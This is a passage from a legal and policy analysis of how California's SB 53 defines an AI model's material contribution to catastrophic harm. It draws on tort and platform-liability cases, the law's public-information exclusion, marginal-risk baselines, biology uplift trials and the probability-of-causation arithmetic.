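The closest match to SB 53's wording in American technology law is in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a case about a roommate website. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but a site loses that protection for content it helped create or develop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had to decide what counts as helping.

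Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. Everyone who signed up had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and the site used the answers to filter searches. Fair housing groups argued that this was illegal discrimination. The court held that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct." Roommates.com had done so by demanding the answers and using them to filter people. But it kept its immunity for an open comments box in which some users had written discriminatory remarks, because it hadn't encouraged them to. Nor does an ordinary search engine contribute materially to discrimination when someone uses it to look for a "white roommate." In 2012 the same court decided that the housing laws didn't apply to choosing a roommate, so the site had done nothing illegal.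 Courts still use the test.

In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, added that an act isn't a material contribution merely because the unlawful content couldn't have appeared without it. The site must be responsible for what makes the content unlawful.

The model that wrote instructions for making a poison meets this test, because the instructions are the dangerous part. The chemist friend doesn't change that, since the model is still responsible for what it wrote. Suppose instead that the attacker could make the chemical but couldn't read a delivery form in a foreign language. The model translated the form, and the attack wouldn't have happened without the translation. By analogy with *Roommates.com*, this isn't a material contribution, because the translation wasn't dangerous and the model would have translated the same form for any other customer.

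A California injury court might well disagree. In both *Mitchell* and *Rutherford*, the Supreme Court of California warned against letting a defendant whose conduct was clearly a but-for cause of harm escape liability by calling the contribution insubstantial. SB 53 seems closer to *Roommates.com*, because its combined-software exclusion implies that a model can be part of a harmful combination without materially contributing to the harm. But the Ninth Circuit was dealing with contributions to illegality, while SB 53 concerns contributions to death, injury and property loss, which can include legal acts.

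### Social media and a nightclub attack

On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that allows suits against anyone who aids an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance." They argued that the companies knew the group used their sites to recruit and raise money, and that the sites' algorithms recommended its posts.

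In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. They had offered the Islamic State the same service they offered everyone else, and the relatives didn't allege that the gunman had used the sites to plan the attack. The Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing. It left open whether a company could be liable for selling unusually dangerous goods, and pointed to a 1943 case about a firm that mailed a doctor far more morphine than a normal practice would need. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court followed *Taamneh* and rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels.

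The developer in the chemical attack would probably win under *Taamneh*, because it didn't know about the attacker and offered him the same product as everyone else. But the model's help was much closer to the attack than anything Twitter did, because it gave the attacker a missing piece of his plan when he asked for it. If the company's staff had read the conversation, understood it and kept the account open, the victims would have a much stronger case.

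The tests give these answers for different versions of the attack:

| What the model did | More than negligible (*Bonnington*) | Substantial factor (California) | Responsible for the dangerous part (*Roommates.com*) | Knowing, substantial help (*Taamneh*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote instructions the attacker couldn't get elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Wrote instructions a friend would have supplied | Probably | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
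| Translated a form the attacker couldn't otherwise read | Probably | Probably | No | No |
| Corrected the spelling in the attacker's notes | No | No | No | No |

### When a crime breaks the chain

The developer could also argue that the attacker, not the model, killed these people. In injury law, a later act by someone else can be a *superseding cause*, which relieves the first person of liability. Courts once treated deliberate crimes as superseding causes almost automatically. Under California's standard jury instruction on the subject, a crime now excuses the defendant only if it was an extraordinary response to the situation, the defendant had no reason to expect it, and the harm was different in kind from what one could have expected.

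*Landeros v. Flood* (1976) shows that a later crime doesn't necessarily break the chain of causation. A doctor treated a baby whose injuries suggested abuse, but he didn't recognize the pattern or report it, and the hospital sent her home. Her mother and the mother's partner then injured her again. The Supreme Court of California let the case go ahead because the danger of another beating was the reason a careful doctor would have acted.

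The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a suit against fertilizer companies over the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Applying Oklahoma law, it held that the companies couldn't have foreseen the attack, partly because such a bomb was very hard to make. An AI developer would have trouble using that argument if its model can give amateurs the expertise they lack, because the difficulty of making a weapon would no longer be a reason to think an attack unlikely. A developer that has tested its model for this ability would also find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen its misuse.

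SB 53 also suggests that a deliberate crime by someone else does not always break the chain of causation. One of its categories is "expert-level assistance" with a weapon that could kill large numbers of people, and the person who receives that assistance will normally be planning a crime. If every deliberate crime broke the chain, the category would cover almost nothing. The Act has no separate rule on intervening human actors, whereas New York legislators wrote one, alongside a requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as narrower.

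### From injury claims to a disclosure law

Courts usually presume that legislators who borrow an established legal phrase also borrow its meaning. That presumption is weaker for "materially contribute," because the established phrase in California injury law is "substantial factor." Legislators may have wanted a different test, or they may not have been thinking about injury law.

Judges in injury cases can also set a low threshold because they have other ways to limit what a defendant pays. Owens-Illinois, with 1.2 percent of the fault, owed only $2,160 for the family's noneconomic losses, such as grief. It owed $177,047 for economic losses because California lets victims collect those in full from any wrongdoer. SB 53 has no similar way to divide responsibility, because a risk either falls within its definition or doesn't.

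On the other hand, a mistake harms the developer much less. The main duties listed in Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) are all to publish or report something. A company that treats a small contribution as material mostly wastes some time and paper, while one that treats a large contribution as immaterial may leave the state unaware of a serious danger. This seems another good reason to keep the threshold low, as long as it still excludes the spelling corrections.

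The injury cases are probably a better guide to "materially contribute" than disclosure law is, because "materially" here describes a contribution to harm, not a fact in a document. In a disclosure case, *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote. SB 53's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements may well use the word in a similar way. If "materially contribute" did too, a contribution would be material when someone responsible for preventing attacks would want to know about it. A safety official would want to know that a model writes working instructions for a poison, even if some attackers have friends who could help them, but wouldn't care that it translates delivery forms.

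*Taamneh* is the hardest of these decisions to apply to frontier AI laws. A catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable, but the developer doesn't have to know about any particular attacker. If the laws required that knowledge, companies would have almost nothing to assess until someone had started planning an attack.

*Rutherford* may be more useful for assessing a new model than for suing over an attack. A safety team can't prove that its model will make the difference to an attack that hasn't happened, but it can estimate how much the model adds to the risk. This could count the same uncertainty twice, because the definition already requires a "material risk" of a material contribution, and a risk of adding to a risk could be very remote. Still, in *Williams*, the Privy Council accepted that estimates of risk can be important for choices about the future, but urged caution about using a "doubling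 of risk" to prove what caused a past injury.

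## Harm that public information would have enabled anyway

To estimate how much its model adds to a risk, a safety team has to subtract what attackers could already do without it. SB 53's public-information exclusion does some of this subtraction. If a model only repeats information people can already find, the risk from that output isn't a catastrophic risk under the law, however many people it could kill. A developer that can rely on the exclusion doesn't need to argue about whether its model was a but-for cause of the harm or a substantial factor in it.

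The exclusion matters mostly for weapons. It covers only "information that a frontier model outputs," while the rest of the definition concerns things a model does, such as attacking a network or escaping control. If a model acting alone shuts down a power grid with a publicly available hacking tool, the exclusion doesn't apply, because the harm comes from the attack rather than from information the model output.

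### Two versions of the exclusion

AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person." SB 53 omits "reasonably" and "by an ordinary person," and instead requires that the information be publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form." Under SB 53, no foundation model counts as a public source, whereas SB 1047 ruled out only covered models, which were very expensive to train.

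Suppose a free journal article describes how to make a poison, in language only a chemist could follow, and a model repeats it almost word for word. SB 53 excludes the risk because the model's answer closely matches a public source. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that the information wasn't reasonably accessible to an ordinary person. Now suppose the method is scattered across dozens of easy-to-read web pages, and a model collects it into one plan. SB 1047 would probably have excluded the risk, since an ordinary person could read every page, but SB 53 probably doesn't, because no single page closely resembles the plan.

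| What the model outputs | Excluded under SB 1047? | Excluded under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A page from a popular encyclopedia | Yes | Yes |
| A near copy of a free article that only specialists can follow | Arguably not | Yes |
| One plan assembled from dozens of easy web pages | Probably | Probably not |
| An answer that a cheap downloadable model also gives, but no website does | Yes, if an ordinary person could run that model | No |

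Language models are especially good at assembling scattered facts, so the words "substantially similar form" may remove much of the protection that SB 1047 offered developers.

### Marginal risk

Legislators added the exclusion to satisfy opponents, but it also fits the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) gave that advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, when the evidence on AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks was so incomplete that some experts thought such harms were decades away and others expected them within months.

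The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared a frontier model with a search engine and imagined the model guiding someone through making "a previously unknown pathogen." This case is easy because nobody has published a recipe for an unknown pathogen. The committee's other example, a classroom exercise at MIT, is harder. Students with chatbots took less than an hour to identify four pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The chatbots also produced protocols for making them and pointed to DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. Much of this information was probably already online, and the chatbots gathered it for people who wouldn't have known what to look for.

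Bommasani had helped to develop the idea of marginal risk for AI the year before. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, considered models whose weights anyone can download. One researcher could call such a model dangerous because it gives accurate information about pathogens, and another could call it harmless because the same information is on the internet. To settle such disputes they proposed a six-step analysis:

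1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Work out how much risk exists without the model.
3. Work out what defenses exist without the model.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

They applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. In their own trial runs, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for security flaws, because hackers had long had tools for that. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which downloadable models had made much easier for amateurs to produce.

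SB 53's exclusion reflects only part of this analysis because it ignores defenses. If every DNA supplier screened its orders perfectly, an unpublished recipe for a virus might add little danger. A developer whose model provided the recipe still couldn't use the exclusion, because the recipe wasn't public, but it could argue that the risk wasn't "material."

### The choice of baseline

Many critics of marginal risk accept the idea but object to the *baseline*, the situation a company compares its model against. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favors measuring marginal risk for dangers that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. But it says that people often don't specify whether the baseline includes current AI systems. It also warns that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the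 others will.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025, at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta, for example, would treat a model as critical only if the feared attack wouldn't happen without "this particular model." Williams and colleagues considered this use of marginal risk unusual, and thought it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

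*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If companies use the second baseline, each new model can look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total danger grows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern and adds that developers still lack a shared baseline.

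The blog post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and rejects marginal risk as an excuse. It argues that a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic doesn't become acceptable when another opens with equally poor security. A commenter imagined three companies racing to build superhuman AI, each with an 80 percent chance of building it and, if it gets there first, a 90 percent chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of disaster is about 89 percent with all three companies and about 86 percent with two, so the third could claim to have added less than three percentage points.

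### Ignoring other AI models

SB 53 does not count information as public if it is available only from foundation models, even if one of them is a free model that thousands of people already have on their laptops.

This keeps the standard from gradually weakening as each company compares its model with the previous company's. But a company may have to assess and report a danger that it barely affects. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes the opposite approach for downloadable models. It recommends comparing them with both existing tools and proprietary models, and treats the added risk as minimal if they only provide what is already cheap and easy to get.

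A developer that can't use the exclusion might make the same argument under the main definition, claiming that its model doesn't "materially contribute" because attackers would have used another one. A court would have a good reason to resist this claim, because accepting it would bring back the comparison with other models that legislators had ruled out. But the developer would still have an argument, because the exclusion only identifies some risks that never count and doesn't make every other contribution material.

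The baseline could also shift as chatbot output becomes public, which legislators may not have considered. Suppose someone posts a chatbot's weapon recipe on a forum. The forum is a source other than a foundation model, so on a literal reading, the developer of any later model that repeats the recipe could claim the exclusion. The state might reply that the chatbot is still the real source, but it is often impossible to prove who or what wrote an anonymous post. A baseline without AI will become harder to reconstruct as models write more of the web. Even a search engine may no longer provide one, because its list of links would count as a public source but an AI-written summary above the list presumably wouldn't.

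### A synthesis of fifty papers

Suppose fifty public papers each describe one part of making a weapon, and a model turns them into two pages of instructions. Because every fact in the instructions is public, the developer could argue that the model only saved the attacker time reading the papers.

That argument would have been strong under SB 1047, but it leaves the word "form" in SB 53 with almost no effect. It also fits badly with the committee's explanation, which treats the ability to synthesize information as the difference between a frontier model and a search engine. As a rough analogy, California's trade secret law protects a "compilation" that has value because it isn't generally known. Choosing and arranging facts can create that value, and courts have accepted that a company can build such a compilation partly or wholly from public facts.

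The synthesis might still be substantially similar to something public. The model has added little if a review article already combines 48 of the papers, and nothing if the papers are chapters of one manual and it prints them in order. But the papers might disagree about a crucial step. If 49 describe a method that fails and the model picks the one paper whose method works, its choice is useful information that none of the papers contains.

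A plain-English version of a single technical paper is a harder case. The facts and their order stay the same, but many more people can use them. A court that took "form" to mean the structure of the information would probably exclude the risk, while one that considered who could use the answer probably wouldn't. Because legislators deleted the reference to an ordinary person from the exclusion, the developer has the better textual argument for excluding the risk, though the committee's concern about models guiding untrained users supports counting it.

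One practical test would be to give some people the sources and others the model's answer, and compare how well they do. Uplift experiments do something similar. If the people with the sources do much worse, it is hard to call the two forms substantially similar in any sense that matters for safety.

### Troubleshooting and "expert-level assistance"

Much of the help a model gives is advice on a user's specific problem rather than a document. An amateur might describe a failed batch of a chemical and ask what went wrong, and the model might reply that he heated it too quickly. The developer could argue that this reply is information, and that every textbook warns against doing so.

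Whether troubleshooting counts as "information" probably matters less than it seems. If it doesn't, the exclusion doesn't apply. If it does, the developer still has to find a public source for it, and nobody has published a diagnosis of this man's batch. The developer's best hope is a public source, such as a troubleshooting table, that links the same symptom to the same cause. That might work for a common mistake with an obvious symptom, but it would work less well for a long conversation in which the model asks questions, rules out causes and changes its advice as the man reports back.

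Such a conversation also resembles what SB 53 calls "expert-level assistance," the phrase that brings weapons into its definition of catastrophic risk. The Act doesn't define the phrase, and the committee explains it only by saying that the listed acts once "would have required expert-level knowledge." That could mean that a model gives expert-level assistance whenever it passes on something only experts used to know. But that reading would also cover a librarian who hands over a chemistry textbook, and few people would call that expert-level assistance.

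The word "assistance" suggests help closer to what a hired expert gives, such as looking at the work, noticing a mistake and recommending what to try next. SB 1047 had no such phrase for weapons. For cyberattacks it used "precise instructions," which a static document can contain. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists by the spring of 2025. If the law requires only expert knowledge, models met that standard some time ago, but if it requires the kind of help an expert gives in person, a developer has to examine how its model behaves over a whole project.

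On either reading, a conversation can mix public and new information, and the exclusion removes only the risk that comes from the public part. If a model gives an attacker 90 answers he could have found online and ten he couldn't, the developer has to consider what those ten add to a plan the attacker could have put together from public sources. They might be trivial details or the steps that every previous amateur had failed to complete.

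### Paywalls, archives and foreign languages

SB 53 doesn't define "publicly accessible" either. An article that costs $40 is probably accessible, since anyone can buy it. A database that admits only vetted laboratories probably isn't. A leaked military manual on an open website seems to be accessible, because the exclusion doesn't require the publisher to have acted lawfully.

It is harder to decide whether information in an obscure source counts as public. Patent law has a similar problem, because an inventor can't patent something that an earlier publication already disclosed. In *In re Hall* (1986), a federal appeals court held that a single doctoral thesis, catalogued in a German university library, was accessible enough to count. That standard would help a developer whose model repeats a recipe from an obscure dissertation. But patent courts assume a skilled person who searches with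 reasonable diligence, while weapons laws partly concern amateurs who wouldn't know where to look. SB 1047's phrase "ordinary person" would have addressed this difference directly. Without it, a California court has less reason to consider how many people would have found the source.

The same developer might have trouble if the dissertation is in German and the attacker reads only English. A translation keeps the facts and their order, so it may be "substantially similar" to the original, but it also gives the attacker information he couldn't have read himself. If he would otherwise have used another foundation model to translate the dissertation, a court might have to ignore that option.

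The exclusion applies if the information "is" publicly accessible, but a safety team can only check what is public when it assesses the model. If a journal publishes the same method a month later, the definition seems to stop covering the risk, and if a website then removes the only public copy, the definition seems to cover it again. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but it doesn't require them to keep searching for sources between reviews.

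### Las Vegas and the burden of proof

OpenAI has already responded to one attack by saying that the information ChatGPT gave the attacker was public. On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a U.S. Army Green Beret, shot himself inside a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). Seven people had minor injuries, and the hotel was almost undamaged.

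SB 53 was not yet law, and the explosion would not have met its definition of catastrophic risk. Seven injuries are far below the casualty threshold, and fireworks and fuel aren't on the list of weapons. But the public argument afterward was about the same issue as the exclusion, whether public information would have enabled the harm anyway.

Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer" and said it was the first U.S. case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had also given warnings, according to CBS News in *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. Both statements could be true, since public information can help someone build a bomb. But the public couldn't check either one. The authorities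 had described Livelsberger's questions but not ChatGPT's answers, as Tucker reported in *Green Beret who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used AI to plan*.

To find out what ChatGPT might have told Livelsberger, a local reporter asked it his 22 questions again. It answered 21 in depth and refused one, about which ammunition would be sure to set off the explosive, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). This took less than eight minutes. The test is only modest evidence of what Livelsberger saw, because ChatGPT can answer the same question differently on different days.

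The experts the newspaper consulted disagreed about how much this mattered. Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University saw nothing that Livelsberger couldn't have found elsewhere. David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University thought that people could have asked the same question about public libraries decades ago, and that a chatbot differs from a search engine in its speed and interface. Emma Pierson of the University of California, Berkeley, thought a model should refuse to give answers like these, which included lists of guns that could ignite explosives. A commentary in Fortune (2025) accepted that the information was available elsewhere but argued that the problem was the chatbot's ease of use.

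OpenAI's statement would meet only part of SB 53's test. Many websites presumably give the legal limit on buying an explosive in much the same words, but a list of guns chosen to suit one explosive may not be online in a similar form, even if each gun's specifications are public. OpenAI didn't identify any sources, and it had no legal duty to.

In a lawsuit under SB 53, somebody would have to identify the public sources. California courts generally require a party that relies on an exception to a statute to prove that it applies, which suggests that the developer would have to show that the information was public. The developer could answer that the exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, and that the Attorney General has to prove every part of a violation. But the state would then have to prove that the information appears nowhere in public, which is close to impossible,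 while the developer would only need to produce one web page to disprove it. A sensible court would probably make the developer produce a source and then let the state argue that it isn't substantially similar to what the model provided.

The outcome of such a case could depend on the developer's records. SB 1047 would have required a developer to record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. SB 53 has no equivalent rule. If a developer dismissed a danger years ago because the information was public, it may not have kept a list of the sources it had in mind.

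## Biology trials as evidence of material contribution

A developer that can list every public source would still have to show how much its model adds to them. Researchers can estimate this with an *uplift trial*, in which one group has a model and the internet, another has only the internet, and both attempt the same tasks. These trials are the most direct evidence available on the question in SB 53, because the internet-only group shows roughly what people could have done with public information alone.

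### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received training in safety and in using language models, but none in biology.

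The five tasks were measuring liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless research virus and measuring RNA. The researchers announced in advance that their main result would be the share of people who completed the middle three tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but with so few successes the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

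The trial was too small for a developer to cite this result as proof that models contribute nothing. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. The actual rates were much lower, and the researchers later calculated that this left them only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Several other results favored the group with models. Of the people with models, 68.8 percent completed the cell-growing task, against 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and that difference was significant. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

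Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5 percent probability that models help at all. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it deserves less weight than one they had announced beforehand, but it uses far more of the data than a count of the nine people who completed the main sequence.

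The trial's baseline fits SB 53 well. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries for the internet group, so its members had no help from foundation models, and the law's public-information exclusion doesn't count foundation models as public sources either. The other group fits less well, because its members could switch freely among three companies' models, while the legal test is what one developer's activities contribute. If only one company's models were useful, the combined result would exaggerate the contribution of the other two.

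### Answering questions and writing plans

Models seem to help novices much more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and completed coding tasks with or without models. After statistical adjustment, their accuracy was about 5 percent without models and more than 17 percent with them. Scale Labs, which worked on the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio and university researchers, reports that novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several tests. The exception was a test of long written answers about virology, on which the two groups scored similarly.

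The participants in the laboratory trial had equally knowledgeable models. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that one of them, OpenAI's o3, performed twice as well as expert virologists on a difficult written test. Yet the participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn some laboratory skills more easily by watching. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and novices may not know enough to notice. A high score on a written test is therefore weak evidence that a model would materially contribute to a physical attack.

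Anthropic ran its own trial with Claude Opus 4, which was also one of the models used in the laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it reviewed, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

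Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 draws on this trial and a range of other tests. The company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require its "ASL-3" safeguards, a stricter tier of protection, so it released the model with them. This doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, because although Hong and colleagues didn't detect a significant amount of help, their confidence interval doesn't rule it out.

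A grade for a plan is also harder to use as evidence than a success rate. Suppose plans written with a model score 60 out of 100 and plans written without one score 30. The model hasn't necessarily doubled anyone's chance of success, because both sets of plans might omit the same essential step and fail.

Chance alone can also produce large differences between small groups. Suppose nine people attempt a task with the model and nine attempt it without, and three succeed with the model but only one without it. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but even if the model made no difference, at least three of the four successes would fall in the model group by chance about 29 percent of the time.

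### Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains two thresholds the company has since adopted for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can effectively replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

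Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, gives the model the same classification because its weaknesses limit how well it can substitute for scarce experts. In November Anthropic also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

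CB-1 is close to SB 53's standard for weapons. A company that thinks its model could meaningfully help an amateur make a weapon would have trouble arguing that the help was immaterial. It could still argue that the *risk* was immaterial, because its safeguards would stop nearly everyone who asked or because very few people would try. CB-2 is stricter than the statute, which covers known weapons as well as novel ones, so a model that hasn't reached CB-2 could still pose a catastrophic risk.

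Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Two models with the same classification may therefore have undergone different tests.

### The probability of causation

If a trial gave precise success rates for a whole attack, lawyers and epidemiologists would start with the *relative risk* (RR), which here is the chance of success with the model divided by the chance without it.

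Call the chance with the model *p*₁ and the chance without it *p*₀. If *N* attackers use the model, *N* × *p*₁ of them succeed. If the model never spoils an attempt that would otherwise have worked, *N* × *p*₀ of them would have succeeded anyway, and the remaining *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) owe their success to the model. Their share of all the successes is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁ = 1 − 1/RR

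This is the *probability of causation*, the chance that the model made the difference for a randomly chosen attacker who used it and succeeded.

If a model raises the chance of success from 2 percent to 5 percent, 50 of every 1,000 attackers succeed, and 20 of them would have succeeded anyway. The relative risk is 2.5 and the probability of causation is 60 percent, which is enough for a plaintiff who has to show that the attack more likely than not would have failed without the model. If a model instead raises the chance from 4 percent to 5 percent, 40 of the 50 successful attackers would have succeeded anyway. The relative risk is then 1.25 and the probability of causation is only 20 percent, so the plaintiff's claim fails even though the model added ten successful attacks per 1,000 attempts.

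| Chance without the model | Chance with it | Relative risk | Probability of causation | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 2.5 | 60% | 30 |
| 4% | 5% | 1.25 | 20% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 33% | 200 |

The model with the highest probability of causation in this table adds the fewest attacks. The number of extra attacks matters more than that probability to a safety team applying SB 53, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under the Act even if no victim could win a lawsuit based on these figures.

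The last row also shows why a test that requires the risk to double works poorly for skilled attackers. If a team would succeed more than half the time without a model, doubling its chances would put them above 100 percent, which is impossible.

The estimate of 1.42 from Hong and colleagues gives a probability of causation of about 30 percent. The top of their interval gives 62 percent, while at the bottom, models reduce a novice's chance of success. On these data, models probably help but probably don't double the chance of success. The on-screen study's headline figure of 4.16 doesn't fit the formula, because it is a ratio of odds and the formula needs a ratio of probabilities, or relative risk. That study's increase from 5 to 17 percent is a relative risk of 3.4, which gives about 71 percent, but this is the probability that the model made the difference in getting a correct answer, not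 in making a weapon.

The formula gives only a minimum probability of causation if a model sometimes ruins attempts that would have succeeded. Suppose 40 of 1,000 attackers would have succeeded without a model, but its bad advice ruins the work of 30 of them. If 50 people still succeed with the model, only ten of them would have done so anyway, and the probability of causation is 80 percent instead of the 20 percent the formula gives. A trial's success rates would be the same whether the model ruined those 30 attempts or none. Bad advice was common in the laboratory trial, so its main result doesn't show that models made no difference to the four people who succeeded with them.

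The formula also measures only but-for causation. All 50 successful attackers may have followed the model's instructions, including the 40 who would have succeeded without it. If "materially contribute" doesn't require a but-for cause, the model might have materially contributed to all 50 attacks. Comparing success rates wouldn't show this, but the attackers' conversations with the model might.

### "Doubling of risk" in court

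When the relative risk is exactly 2, the probability of causation is one half. Some courts therefore let a jury find that a chemical caused a person's disease if the relative risk is above 2, a rule of thumb used mostly in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in a manual for American judges, that courts use this rule because studies of groups can show that a chemical causes a disease in general but not that it caused one person's disease.

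Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), a post on a defense lawyer's blog, notes that much of the chapter survives in the manual's 2025 edition. The first edition, from 1994, had called a relative risk above 2 "the threshold," and Tortini recounts that lawyers for companies quickly adopted it as a minimum for plaintiffs. Tortini also quotes a 2004 ruling on silicone breast implants, in which a federal court in California held that plaintiffs needed a relative risk above 2 to infer the cause of one person's disease from population studies.

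Other judges have been less strict. In *Magistrini v. One Hour Martinizing Dry Cleaning* (2002), a federal court in New Jersey weighed a relative risk of 2 alongside the other evidence rather than treating it as a "password" that settles causation. In *Williams* (2016), the Privy Council warned about the same reasoning.

Green and colleagues list several assumptions behind the rule, and most of them would cause trouble in a case about an AI model:

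- **The plaintiff must resemble the people in the study.** In a case about an attack, the comparison would be with the attacker, who may have more money, time or training than a paid undergraduate.
- **The exposure must not merely speed up the harm.** If a chemical makes people ill sooner but everyone eventually falls ill anyway, a study may find little or no increase in risk. Similarly, if everyone in a trial eventually succeeds, the relative risk is 1 even if the model saved each person months. Those months could matter a great deal if the police are looking for the attacker.
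- **The exposure must act independently of other causes.** Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but together they multiply it by 50 or 60. A model might likewise help a trained chemist far more than a beginner, or far less, and a trial with beginners can't show which.

Facts about the individual can also change the calculation. In the manual's example, genes alone cause half of the cases of a disease that would occur without exposure to a chemical. If tests rule out a genetic cause in one patient, a relative risk above 1.5 might be enough.

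The same reasoning could help the victims when a model raises the chance of success from 4 percent to 5 percent. Of every 1,000 attackers, 40 would succeed without the model and another ten would succeed only with it. Suppose 35 of the 40 had a scientist friend to help them, while none of the ten did. If the police establish that this attacker had no such friend, he is one of 15 successful attackers without one, ten of whom needed the model. The probability of causation rises from 20 percent to 67 percent.

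The average can also hide large differences between people. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a risk that is 1.5 times higher on average is five times higher for a tenth of the population and only 1.1 times higher for everyone else. The probability of causation is 80 percent in the first group and 9 percent in the second. Hong and colleagues looked for such differences in the cell-growing task and found none. People who used models more didn't do better, and neither did people with more experience using them. But too few people completed the harder tasks for the researchers to look for differences in those.

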